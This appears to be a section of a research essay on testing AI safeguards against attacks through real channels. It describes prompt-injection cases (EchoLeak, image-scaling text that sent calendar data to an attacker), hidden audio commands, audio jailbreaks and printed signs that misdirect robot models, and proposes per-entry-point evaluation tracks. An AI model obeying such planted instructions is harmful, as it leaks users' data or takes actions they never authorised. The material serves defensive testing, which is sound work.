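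### Two flaws in real products

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email, and if Copilot later retrieved it while answering a question, the answer could leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

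A refusal test would not have found EchoLeak, because the employee's question was innocent. Pasting hostile emails into the model's prompt might have shown that the model could follow their instructions, but not that data could then leave the company. To find the whole flaw, testers would have had to send an email from outside, let Copilot retrieve it normally, and watch what the finished product did with the answer.

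Chu mentions a more recent case, ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability in Claude's browser extension. Testers can plant text in web pages to see whether the model obeys it, but a fault in the extension can undermine even a model that resists all such text. Finding such faults takes a conventional security review of the extension as well as tests of the model.

ShadowPrompt and an espionage campaign that used Claude are limited evidence that attackers are actively exploiting these weaknesses, though Chu cites both as confirmation. ShadowPrompt was a vulnerability, which shows only that an attack was possible. In the espionage campaign, the spies gave Claude instructions themselves, so it was not an indirect prompt injection.

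### What still stands in the attacker's way

Attacks that often succeed in tests may do little harm in use, because a real attacker also has to get the agent to read the text. In a hypothetical example, an agent reads 1,000 outside texts a day, one in 100,000 contains an attack, the model follows 2 per cent of those attacks, and the agent's permissions block half of the ones it follows. That agent would do something harmful about once in 27 years. A million such agents would do so about 100 times a day, so a risk that is acceptable to a single user could be serious for the company that runs the service.

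The first step is also much easier for an attacker targeting a particular victim. An email assistant reads whatever arrives, and its owner's address may be public.

Permissions can block an attack even when the model tries to carry it out. In AgentDojo's first tests, the most effective defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text. If a user asked for a summary of her emails, the agent could give itself permission to read messages but not to send them. This defence cut the attacks' success rate to 7.5 per cent. It cannot help when the job requires the tools the attacker needs, as in 17 per cent of the test cases, or when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. It also doesn't stop an attack that only changes the answer, such as text in a hotel listing that gets the agent to recommend that hotel.

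Many real attackers may also be less capable than the ones in these tests. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are still worth having because they can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. For those attacks, the low rates from fixed tests may be the better estimate of the risk. But that could change quickly once a good attack becomes public, because copying it would take far less skill than inventing it. In Gray Swan's competition, one participant's template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

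## Models that take in sound and images

General-purpose models now accept speech and pictures as well as text, so a stranger can reach an assistant without sending an email or editing a web page. Someone at the next table can speak an instruction that a phone picks up, and a poster can display one to a robot. Researchers usually test these models by giving them sound and pictures as files. This is close to real use when an attacker can upload a file, but it leaves out most of the path from the attacker to the model when the attack has to go through a microphone or camera.

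### From a sound file to a room

An attacker who supplies a waveform file chooses every number in it, but one who plays the sound in a room controls only what leaves the loudspeaker. In open air, the sound power reaching a microphone falls with the square of the distance. If a user speaks half a metre from a phone and an equally loud loudspeaker stands two metres away, the attacker's sound arrives with one-sixteenth of the power of the user's voice. Indoors, echoes make the drop smaller but blur the sound. Loudspeakers also send high frequencies forward in a narrow beam, so a phone off to one side picks up a duller version.

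If the user is talking at the same time, the microphone records both voices mixed together. The phone or app then usually compresses the recording before the model receives it, which discards detail that people hardly miss but an attack may need.

Testers can separate the effect of an attack from the effect of playback by also playing unaltered speech through the same equipment. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) did this with 100 sentences, a loudspeaker and smartphones. The speech recogniser's word error rate was 7.45 per cent for ordinary speech and 78.23 per cent for the attacked versions, so playback alone caused few errors and the attack still worked. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) assumes that someone has already tampered with the model. Its attack had a larger effect when the audio was supplied as a file, but the error rate was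 still 80 per cent or more when the audio was played through loudspeakers one metre away. Both results measure wrong words, and garbling a transcript is easier than making an assistant carry out a chosen command.

Tests on audio files can also misidentify the most dangerous attack. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) compared two attacks on models that match sounds with text descriptions, first as files and then played through a cheap loudspeaker outdoors. The attack that worked best as a file against public models remained strong when played aloud, but the other held up better.

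### Commands hidden under a conversation

In *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues studied an attacker who plays a command near someone already talking to an assistant. Their benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity (July 2026), contains 2,160 attack samples covering eight everyday uses, such as banking, navigation and smart homes. The attacks use ten methods to disguise the command. Some make it inaudible to people, some distort it until it resembles noise, and some leave it audible but hard to follow, for example by using a foreign language.

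The researchers mixed each command with a harmless spoken request in software and gave the result to eleven models, which could call more than 50 simulated tools. An attack succeeded if the model's replies and tool calls followed the hidden command. The average success rate was 49.4 per cent over all eleven models and 69.1 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro, where individual methods ranged from 16 to 92 per cent. Four of the models show why the success rate needs a second figure beside it:

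| Model | Hidden commands followed | User's request completed, no attack | User's request completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.1% | 93.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 82.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 83.0% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.0% | 42.0% | 10.1% |

Flash-Lite looks the safest, but it completed fewer than half of the ordinary requests even without an attack. It probably failed to understand many of the hidden commands, much as weak models in AgentDojo accepted the attacker's task but could not finish it. Better speech recognition seems to help the attacker as well as the user. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may pick up hidden speech even better or may have been trained to ignore it.

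The attack's average success rate ranged from about 20 to 61 per cent, depending on the wording of the short phrase that introduced the hidden command.

An inaudible method was the most successful in the file test, at 82 per cent on average. Such methods depend on how a real microphone responds to ultrasound, and the file test bypasses the microphone. The highest score in the benchmark is therefore one of the hardest to carry over to a real device.

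### Moving the loudspeaker

Liu and colleagues also played the attacks aloud. They placed the source half a metre from the device, moved it around the device in steps of 15 degrees and tried each combination 20 times. The average success rate fell from 69 per cent head-on to 28 per cent at a right angle, though some combinations of model and method still worked about half the time at that angle.

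The head-on figure is an average over several models and all ten methods, so its nearest equivalent in the file test is the 49.4 per cent for all eleven models, not the Gemini 3 Pro result it happens to match. The head-on figure may be higher because the physical test used more vulnerable models, or because playing the sound aloud helped the methods that need a real microphone. The researchers did not report the same models and samples in both tests, so their results don't show how much the room weakened the attack.

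Distance weakened the inaudible attacks most and affected foreign-language commands less. The researchers tried the foreign-language commands on three more models at two, three, four and five metres. They reported one outcome for each model at each distance, and 10 of the 12 attempts worked. One model resisted the command at three metres but followed it at four and five, so chance affects single trials like these.

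The attacker does not need precise timing. In a separate analysis of mixed files, the attack's success rate stayed level or rose as the hidden command covered more of the user's speech. But when the command covered more than three-quarters of the speech, the models often completed fewer than 20 per cent of the users' own requests, which may alert users that something has gone wrong.

Angle mattered less with the equipment used in *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), which tested another inaudible attack on language models that take spoken input. Between head-on and a right angle, its two success scores fell only from 0.780 to 0.700 and from 0.733 to 0.690. Changing the recording device had a similar effect, with the first score ranging from 0.680 on one phone to 0.780 on another. A steep drop with angle in one study therefore does not guarantee that a phone is protected when it is off to one side.

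Liu and colleagues also tested a commercial product, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with 20 volunteers from their laboratory. Inaudible commands succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Volunteers noticed the foreign-language and dialect commands more often but seldom understood them. In one demonstration, the phone shared its user's live location with the attacker. The inaudible attacks needed a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker, which limits who could carry them out unnoticed in a café.

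The researchers warn that the simulated tool calls "should not be interpreted as proof" that every real product would take the same dangerous action. A bank's app might ask for a fingerprint before a transfer, for example, but the simulation would still have counted the attempted transfer as a success. They also say that the physical results apply to the devices and rooms they tested, and that the distance trials are individual cases rather than full statistics. These warnings are hard to reconcile with their description elsewhere of the results as realistic lower bounds.

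### A recording that sounds harmless

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) presents WhisperInject, an attack that alters the waveform of a harmless spoken phrase, such as a question about the weather, until the model gives a harmful answer. It does not add a second voice. The altered recordings could sound distorted, but five listeners who did not know the phrases beforehand identified the words in all 66 clips they heard.

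The attack requires a copy of the model's weights, and the main tests fed the altered waveform directly to the model. Across five small open-weight models, the attack succeeded on average 46 per cent of the time on one set of harmful requests and 71 per cent on another, as scored by the strictest of three automated judges. The averages from the other two judges were between 59 and 81 per cent.

The researchers then processed the finished recordings in ways that an app or a phone line might, without adjusting the attack to compensate:

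| Processing | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 87.0% | 78.3% | 69.6% |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 65.2% | 69.6% | 56.5% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 26.1% | 34.8% | 69.6% |
| Noise at a tenth of the speech power | 34.8% | 26.1% | 65.2% |
| Resampled to 8 kHz | 13.0% | 17.4% | 43.5% |

Each figure is based on 23 requests, so a single request changes it by more than four points, but the larger differences are still clear. MP3 compression stopped most attacks on the two Qwen models and none on Phi-4, while AAC compression at the same bit rate weakened the Qwen attacks much less. "Compressed audio" is therefore too vague to describe a test condition, and testers need to use the product's format. Resampling to 8 kHz, the rate of a traditional telephone call, weakened the attack on all three models.

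These falls occurred in attacks that were designed without accounting for the channel. An attacker who expected MP3 compression could account for it when computing the attack, as the designers of robust road-sign attacks did with distance and light. The researchers did not try this, and they did not play the recordings in a room or test them on models other than the ones they were made for. Their results are most relevant to a product that runs a public model and accepts uploaded recordings.

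### Blocking the wrong voices

Liu and colleagues also built a defence against hidden commands. It separates overlapping voices, checks whether the quieter one belongs to a different speaker, and transcribes it to look for anything like an instruction. It blocks the input only if all three checks point to an attack. The defence reduced the average success rate of the ten attack methods from 49 to about 14 per cent, but the researchers did not test it against attackers who had adapted to it. They acknowledge that it may fail against a recording or clone of the user's own voice. Replayed synthetic speech is hard to detect even when no other voice overlaps it.

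The defence's false alarm rate depends on where the user is. The researchers mixed 200 harmless requests with background sound from each of six places. The defence wrongly blocked none of the requests at a station, 0.5 per cent in street traffic, 1 per cent on a bus, 1.5 per cent in a park, 14 per cent in a cafeteria and 35 per cent in an office meeting. A test with traffic noise alone would have missed the high rates in the cafeteria and the meeting. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm the command in such cases, though they accept that this is also a burden.

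Defences against jailbreaks, where the speaker is the attacker, have a similar cost. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested two of them on ten open models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests:

| Defence | Average success of five attacks | Success of the strongest attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
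| Input filter | 16.5% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Cautionary system prompt | 6.4% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

The strongest attack used up to 20 spoken versions of the same request, varying things like accent and emotion, and counted as a success if any version worked. The filter barely affected this attack, although it cut the success rate of jailbreaks read aloud in plain speech from 17.6 to 0.4 per cent. A developer who tested the filter only on plain speech would have thought it nearly perfect. The system prompt worked much better against the 20 versions, but it caused 29 more refusals per 100 harmless requests.

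Preparing, running and judging the 20 versions took about 75 seconds per request, compared with three seconds for a plain harmful request. That is little trouble for someone who can upload files. Feng and colleagues used synthetic speech and did not play it through the air, so they present the results as evidence of weaknesses in these models, not as an estimate of how often the attacks would succeed in real use.

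### Pictures that change on the way to the model

Many products also shrink large images before giving them to the model, to save computing power. If a picture shrinks from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, each pixel in the small version replaces a block of 16 in the original. The software may give some pixels in the block far more weight than others, so a detail too faint for the user to notice at full size can dominate the small version that the model receives.

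In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits used this effect to hide text in pictures (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*). The pictures looked harmless at full size, but instructions appeared once the software had shrunk them. In the notation used for clean tests, the attack fails on the original picture (F(a) = 0) and works on the version the channel delivers (F(T(a)) = 1). This attack depends on the channel, which often destroyed the attacks that used printed images and road signs. Inspecting the uploaded file, or testing the model on pictures that are already small, would miss the problem.

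The attack worked on several Google products, including Gemini's website, its command-line tool and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on the AI agent Genspark. In the command-line tool, a user uploaded a picture and the agent sent data from the user's calendar to the attacker's email address. Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers, showed the user the full-size picture while the model received the small one. Products shrink images in different ways, so the researchers first had to work out which method each one used. They showed that the attack was possible in those products at the time, but they reported no success rates, so its reliability is unknown.

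According to a summary on the site AllMind AI, Google acknowledged the research but said that the risk arose only when a user had switched off safeguards, and that the product's default settings were not vulnerable. The calendar theft did depend on the agent being able to use its tools without asking. Trail of Bits traced this to an add-on from another company, Zapier, whose default configuration approved every tool call automatically. Both accounts can be right, since the add-on's defaults are not Google's. But a user who installed the add-on and kept its default settings would still have been exposed, which is a reason to test products with their common add-ons.

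Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded pictures instead of shrinking them, and showing users exactly what the model receives whenever the software changes a picture. A stronger measure, in its view, is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. Confirmation also interrupts honest users, and the researchers did not measure how often. Other inputs may have the same weakness. The abstract of a talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), lists audio transformations among the processing steps that attackers could exploit.

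### Signs that robots read

A printed sign needs no hidden text. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether written instructions could misdirect robots that use a general-purpose model to decide what to do. They put a small robot car in a corridor with another vehicle blocking its way, so that the right command was to stop. Then they placed a printed sign telling the car to go on, either on the other vehicle or beside it, and varied the lighting and positions. The model wrongly told the car to proceed at these rates:

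| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and InternVL was unfit to drive the car even without a sign. Printing the signs seems to have weakened the attack only slightly. When software added signs to stored pictures of street scenes, the success rates were 82 and 55 per cent. The scenes differed, so the comparison is rough, but there was no sharp drop like the one Kurakin and colleagues saw when they photographed finely altered images. Large, clear letters stay readable at a distance and in poor light, which is why signs use them.

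The trials without an attack had no sign. A blank sign, or one with irrelevant words, would have been a better control, because any new object might change the model's decision. GPT-4o's explanations do suggest that the words influenced its decisions. In one case, the model noted that the car might collide if it moved forward, then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

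Burbano and colleagues also tested a simulated drone that had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. When the other roof had a sign declaring it safe, the drone chose that roof in 92 per cent of runs. Every run followed the same flight path. This is a narrow test because an attack can be harmless from one viewpoint and dangerous from another, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*. On stored pictures, signs designed to work across many views of the roofs succeeded 73 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent on views the designers had not used. Signs designed for a single view succeeded 84 per cent of the time on that view and 48 per cent on new ones.

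A self-driving car has to obey a road worker holding up a sign, so ignoring all written instructions is not a workable defence. Accepting instructions only from known people could work in a home but would fail on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the robot has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in its situation. They did not build or test such a defence, so nobody knows how many genuine signs it would reject. Measuring that would take a second set of trials with genuine signs that the robot should obey.

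## A proposal: separate evaluation tracks for AI safeguards

The organisers of the voice challenges gave remote and on-site attacks separate data and rankings, and face-testing laboratories treat a mask held up to a camera differently from a video that bypasses the camera. Developers could similarly test the safeguards of general-purpose AI products with a separate evaluation track for each group of attackers who share an entry point. Each track would have its own threat model, data and score. The proposal below is based on the seven cases, and several of its parts come from other people's work, but nobody has tried it as a whole.

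### Earlier proposals

The closest is a rule for judging evidence. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, list fifteen kinds of evidence that a test environment can provide, such as how realistic its network, timing or attacks are. They grade each kind from absent to strong and apply a weakest-link rule:

strength of a claim about deployment ≤ the lowest grade among the kinds of evidence it needs.

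In one example from Singh and colleagues, a developer tests an agent on simulated websites and wants to conclude that it can safely use people's real accounts. The tests are well recorded and easy to repeat, but they provide no evidence that anything would contain the agent if it had access to real accounts. Under the rule, the developer can therefore claim only that the agent completes tasks in the simulation. They also argue that each channel needs its own validation, since realistic pictures in a simulator are no evidence of how hard a robot will grip. Separate tracks would add failure rates to their grades, which measure only the quality of the evidence, so a safeguard that fails half the time could still earn a strong grade for a careful test.

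*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines entry points by the attacker's capabilities, as the tracks do. In its simulated nuclear control room, run by five AI agents, messages can come from an outsider, someone posing as an insider, a compromised supplier or a compromised auxiliary agent. Lee and colleagues also warn against relying on one overall rate. Across 149 recorded attack sessions, four models lost control of a safety function at similar rates, between 8.7 and 12.1 per cent, but no session defeated all four models, and 50 defeated at least one. The paper breaks down these results by the attacker's strategy and goal rather than by entry point, so it doesn't show which entry point is weakest.

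Wang and colleagues call for a separate, realistic threat model for each type of product, including chatbots, voice assistants, video generators and agents, in their roadmap for testing whole systems. The tracks divide testing further, because a single product can have several entry points for attacks. Sakib and colleagues have already scored agents separately for attacks through tool results and tool descriptions. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report what a model can do without safeguards as well as how it behaves with them.

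### Five tracks

An attack's track depends on who controls the entry point, regardless of the type of data the attack uses. The same picture could be a user's upload, an attachment in a stranger's email, or a poster in front of a robot, and each would belong to a different track.

| Who attacks | What they control | What the channel does | Attack budget | Success measure | False-alarm measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
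| Account holder using the app | Messages and uploads | Adds the company's instructions, filters and any stored memory | Messages before a ban, and number of accounts | Harmful requests that get a usable answer within the budget | Harmless requests refused, including oddly worded ones |
| Developer using the programming interface | Also the system prompt, message history and tools | Passes most of the input on unchanged | Money and number of calls | As for the app, plus jailbreaks that work on most requests | Harmless jobs refused |
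| Third party whose content is fetched | A web page, email, file or tool | Selects, shortens and reformats the content, then mixes it with other text | Items planted, and what the attacker can learn from each | Scenarios in which the agent takes an unauthorised action | Ordinary tasks blocked or left unfinished |
| Person near a sensor | Sounds, signs or objects around the device | Adds distance, angle, noise and compression | Time nearby and price of equipment | Trials in which the system takes the attacker's chosen action | Honest commands or signs ignored, by location |
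| Person who replaces the sensor's data | The whole picture or sound stream | Bypasses the sensor but not the checks on the device | Working days, skill and equipment | Fakes accepted, for each injection method | Genuine users rejected, for each type of device |

A product needs only the tracks that match its entry points. Some tracks need more than one score. For example, a developer whose agent uses outside tools should report separate scores for attacks through tool descriptions and attacks through emails.

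The attack budget makes scores easier to interpret because an attempt takes a different amount of effort in each track. Sending another chat message takes almost no effort, whereas playing another sound in someone's home requires getting near the device again. The first track's budget should include bans because they limit how many messages an attacker can send.

### Rules for running the tests

Testers should run the same attacks twice, once as clean inputs and once through the channel. In the third-party track, they would first paste a hostile email into the model's prompt, then send it from an outside account and let the assistant find it. They should count the attacks that stopped working separately from those that started working, since the two can cancel out. They should also run harmless inputs both ways to see whether the channel causes false alarms. Repeating both conditions with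 the safeguards switched off, as Bowen and colleagues recommend for capability tests, would show whether the safeguards or the channel stopped an attack.

The safeguards need testing with the model they will protect. In Lee and colleagues' control room, adding an AI safety adviser to a full set of guardrails cut the attack success rate from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent when GPT-5.4 mini played every role. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in every role, the rate rose from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent. Each rate comes from 72 sessions, and if the adviser made no difference, a rise of that size would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Even so, the results make it very unlikely that the adviser helped Claude as much as it helped GPT. A developer who changes the model should therefore repeat the tests, even if the safeguards stay the same.

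Each track should include a subset of conditions hidden from developers, such as an unfamiliar file format, a new microphone or a quieter room. The voice organisers used hidden subsets to discover that leading detectors failed on real replay and relied on silence. Testers should report results on the hidden subset separately and replace it once developers have seen it.

A fixed set of attacks lets testers compare results across products and years, but they also need adaptive attackers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they developed some of their recorded attacks against one model, so the set may be harder on models with similar weaknesses. The adaptive attackers should have the budget stated for their track, and testers should report the attackers' success after one attempt, ten attempts and the full budget.

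Some test attacks should combine routes. For example, a hostile document could cause an agent to loosen a permission, and a command played near the microphone could then exploit that permission. Separate tracks could otherwise miss such attacks, as the voice scenarios missed synthetic speech played through a loudspeaker.

The headline result should be the worst track's failure rate, with its uncertainty and the number of attempts, much as face-testing laboratories report the result for the worst type of fake. Results for the other tracks and the false-alarm rates should appear beside it. Gaikwad recommends that benchmarks declare which languages, jurisdictions and settings they do not represent, and testers should likewise list the entry points they left out. Wang and colleagues recommend that testers also estimate and report the gap when a simulated environment is much simpler than the real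 internet.

### A worked example

An invented company makes an assistant that people can use through an app, a programming interface or a speaker at home. The assistant also reads web pages and email. It doesn't check anyone's identity, and account holders can already upload sound files, so the company leaves out the fifth track. It makes 10,000 attempts to attack the assistant:

| Track | Attempts | Safeguard failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
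|---|---|---|---|---|
| App prompts | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | 0.4 to 0.7% |
| Developer prompts | 600 | 12 | 2% | 1.1 to 3.5% |
| Hostile documents | 300 | 60 | 20% | 16 to 25% |
| Sounds played in a room | 100 | 30 | 30% | 22 to 40% |

The pooled failure rate is 147 out of 10,000, or 1.47 per cent. It measures only how much of this particular test set got past the safeguards. Because the company chose the mix, it could bring the rate just below 1 per cent without making the assistant any safer, by running another 10,000 app prompts with the same 0.5 per cent failure rate.

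The company could instead weight each track by its expected share of real attacks. If it assumes 50 per cent through the app, 20 per cent from developers, 25 per cent in documents and 5 per cent as sounds, the result is

0.50 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.05 × 30% = 7.15%.

The weighted rate estimates the share of attacks that will succeed if they arrive in the assumed proportions and resemble those in the test. Chance variation gives it a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, but changing the assumed proportions could shift it more. If 20 per cent of attacks came through the app, 15 per cent from developers, 60 per cent in documents and 5 per cent as sounds, the rate would be 13.9 per cent.

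The worst track's rate, 30 per cent, is how often one attempt through the weakest entry point succeeds. The weighted average can't exceed this rate, whatever the assumed shares. With only 100 trials, though, the true rate could plausibly be from about 22 to 40 per cent. That overlaps the range for documents, so the company can't be certain which track is worse.

The weakest entry point may be different when attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an app user who sent 200 prompts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why the company should also compare tracks at the full number of attempts an attacker can make on each. If an attacker can usually send 200 prompts before being banned but play only one sound before someone notices, the app could be the most dangerous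 entry point despite having the lowest failure rate per attempt.

### Adding costs

Failure rates leave out how much harm each success does. A calculation in the manner of the t-DCF, the cost function from the voice challenges, would add up, over all the tracks,

(attacks × failure rate × cost of a success) + (harmless inputs × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm).

Suppose the company in the example expects 10,000 attacks a month in the original proportions. It gives a success by a developer a high cost because a developer can automate misuse:

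| Track | Attacks a month | Successes | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App prompts | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 500 |
| Developer prompts | 2,000 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Hostile documents | 2,500 | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Sounds played in a room | 500 | 150 | 5 | 750 |

Audio inputs have the highest failure rate, documents account for the most successful attacks, and attacks through developer prompts do the most damage. An engineering team with time to fix only one weakness would need to know whether the company wanted to reduce the failure rate, the number of successful attacks, or the damage.

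The same calculation can show whether a stricter safeguard is worthwhile. The assistant reads a million harmless documents and 2,500 hostile ones a month. It wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, and each false alarm counts as a loss of 0.1. A stricter filter would lower the failure rate for hostile documents from 20 to 8 per cent but raise the false alarm rate to 0.4 per cent. It would prevent 300 successful attacks, avoiding a loss of 1,500, and block another 3,000 harmless documents, adding a loss of 300, so it is worth having. If only 250 hostile documents arrived each month, it would avoid a loss of 150 but still add a loss of 300, so it would not be worthwhile.

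As in the t-DCF, the company should also compare its safeguard with rejecting everything, which for an AI product means closing the entry point. If making users press a button before the speaker listens would stop the sound attacks, and the inconvenience cost only 400 a month, the button would be better than a safeguard that lets through 750 worth of attacks.

Setting these prices takes judgement, and some harms are hard to price at all. If one successful request could help someone make a biological weapon, an average monthly cost would hide the main danger. A company could set a separate limit for such cases and refuse to loosen it for convenience elsewhere.

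### Objections to the tracks

Tests through real channels are expensive. Someone has to set up mail servers, move loudspeakers and supervise the trials. One way to reduce the cost is to run many attacks as files, repeat a smaller number in the room and correct for the difference:

estimated room failure rate = failure rate for all the files + (room rate − file rate) for the attacks tried both ways.

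In an invented example, 34 per cent of 2,000 attacks succeed when submitted as files. Testers then play 100 of them in a room, where seven that had worked as files fail and two that had failed now work. Successes among the 100 fall from 35 to 30, and subtracting that five-point drop from 34 per cent gives an estimated room rate of 29 per cent, with a margin of error of about six points. Testers would need about 210 room trials to be that precise without the file results. The saving disappears if the room changes many results. If 13 attacks stopped working and eight started, the estimate would still be 29 per cent, but the margin would be about nine points, the same as from the 100 room trials alone. The method therefore saves money mainly when the channel changes few results, and small developers may still need shared laboratories.

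There are also too many combinations to test. Five features, such as language, file format, attack style, device and background noise, produce 1,024 combinations if each has four settings. Testers can cover every pair of settings with only 16 of them by using a standard design called an orthogonal array. That would expose a weakness that depends on two settings together, such as a speech generator and a loudspeaker, provided each test included enough attempts. It could miss weaknesses that need three particular settings at once, and adaptive attackers might find only some of those.

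Developers may tune their products to the tracks, as the leading voice detectors had overfitted to simulated replay. Hidden subsets and adaptive attackers make tuning harder, but outsiders can't easily check a secret test, and its contents may leak. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Sending attacks through the real channel could make the test look more like ordinary use, though nobody has shown that this solves the problem.

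Attackers can use more than one channel. Someone who can email a victim and also sit near the victim's speaker has two chances. If the safeguard fails 20 per cent of the time in one track and 30 per cent in the other, and the results are independent, at least one attack would succeed 44 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). An attacker with access to several channels can therefore succeed more often than the worst track's failure rate. Separate tracks could also miss attacks that only work through two entry points together. The combined tests would catch some of these, but testers cannot list them all.

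Nobody knows what share of attacks comes through each entry point, which weakens the weighted average and the cost calculation. Separate results at least let buyers apply their own assumptions. A hospital that turns off the microphone could ignore the audio track, while a company whose agents read thousands of emails could give documents more weight. Logging the entry point of each detected attack would improve the estimates over time, but the logs would miss undetected attacks. The shares would also change after each fix, as attackers moved to other entry points.

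### Fixing problems after release

Some developers might prefer to release a product, watch for misuse and patch what goes wrong. Real use contains combinations that laboratory testers wouldn't think of, and a patch can reach every user of a hosted model within hours. Gaikwad accepts that patching helps. In the small test of requests in other languages, the model gave unsafe answers 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with a 79 per cent jailbreak rate that earlier researchers measured on GPT-4 in 2023. Gaikwad considers the difference consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But the two studies used different models and methods, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from fixing reported incidents.

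Gaikwad mainly objects that developers can fix only the problems that reach them. Public incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they contain fewer of the harms that happen elsewhere. Faster patching would fix the reported problems sooner but would not reveal the unreported ones. Gaikwad says it would count against this argument if reporting systems were found to pick up harms in other languages as quickly as those in English.

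Entry points create a similar problem. A company can see the messages its account holders send, but the victim of a hidden instruction may never learn that an agent leaked a file. If a company notices each successful attack with probability q, about 1/q attacks will succeed by the time it notices the first. That is 20 attacks if q is one in 20, and 1,000 if q is one in 1,000. More will succeed while engineers prepare a fix. Even when victims do report a problem, a company can misread the reports, as the British banks that denied phantom withdrawals did with their customers' many complaints.

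Attacks found after release are also harder to stop in some tracks than in others. Companies can ban account holders and developers, but the author of a hostile web page may have no account. Engineers cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and they may need months to replace a weak sensor in a car or a door lock. Monitoring is most useful where attacks are visible, each success does limited harm and fixes reach users quickly. Elsewhere, companies have to find and fix more of the weaknesses before release. Even a good testing programme would miss some attacks that monitoring would then have to find, and no study has yet measured how many harmful incidents testing in separate tracks would prevent.

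### What official rules already require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed requirements for realistic testing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, hosts the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* in English. Companies that sign must test a model with tools and surrounding software equivalent to those in its expected use, and their testers must match the abilities of people likely to misuse it. If the companies rely on safeguards to keep a risk acceptable, they must also test those safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaking and retraining.

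The chapter also requires external validity, meaning that test results should be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. A company may demonstrate this by documenting how its test environment differs from the real world. That would encourage testers to disclose that they pasted hostile emails straight into a prompt, but it may not make them send the emails through a mail server. The chapter doesn't require a separate failure rate for each entry point.

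The Code's scope is narrower than that of the proposed tracks. CSET describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says that the safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter applies to models, although it recognises that testers should consider the surrounding software where they can foresee it. The large-scale risks it names are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, major cyberattacks and widespread harmful manipulation, so an agent that leaked one company's invoices would probably fall outside its scope.

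Clean tests can also help a model avoid closer scrutiny. A company need not arrange outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, which it shows partly through scores on lightweight benchmarks. It must also know of no change to the safeguards or other features that would materially raise the risk, and foresee no materially different way for harm to occur. But if its benchmarks include only clean inputs, the company may not discover that a new entry point has created one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies against the Code's rules for drawing out a model's abilities. Its examples are computing time, rate limits, surrounding software, tools, retraining and better prompts. These help testers measure what a model can do, but a company could use all of them without sending an attack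 through a real channel.

Britain relies mainly on guidance. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines these safeguards as measures to stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions. That definition fits the app and developer tracks better than the other three, where the attacker may be someone other than the user. However, UK AISI designed its five-step evaluation process to work across threat models, so developers could adapt it. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Each track's failure rate could serve as evidence in a safety case. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names indirect prompt injection as a risk, but it too is voluntary.

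In the United States, NIST sets a numerical limit for missed fakes in remote face checks but has no comparable limit for chat models or agents. When NIST consulted on draft guidance about the misuse of large AI models, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, asked for testers to attack the models in "realistic deployment environments". It also wanted developers to warn companies building on their models that test results might not carry over to other products.

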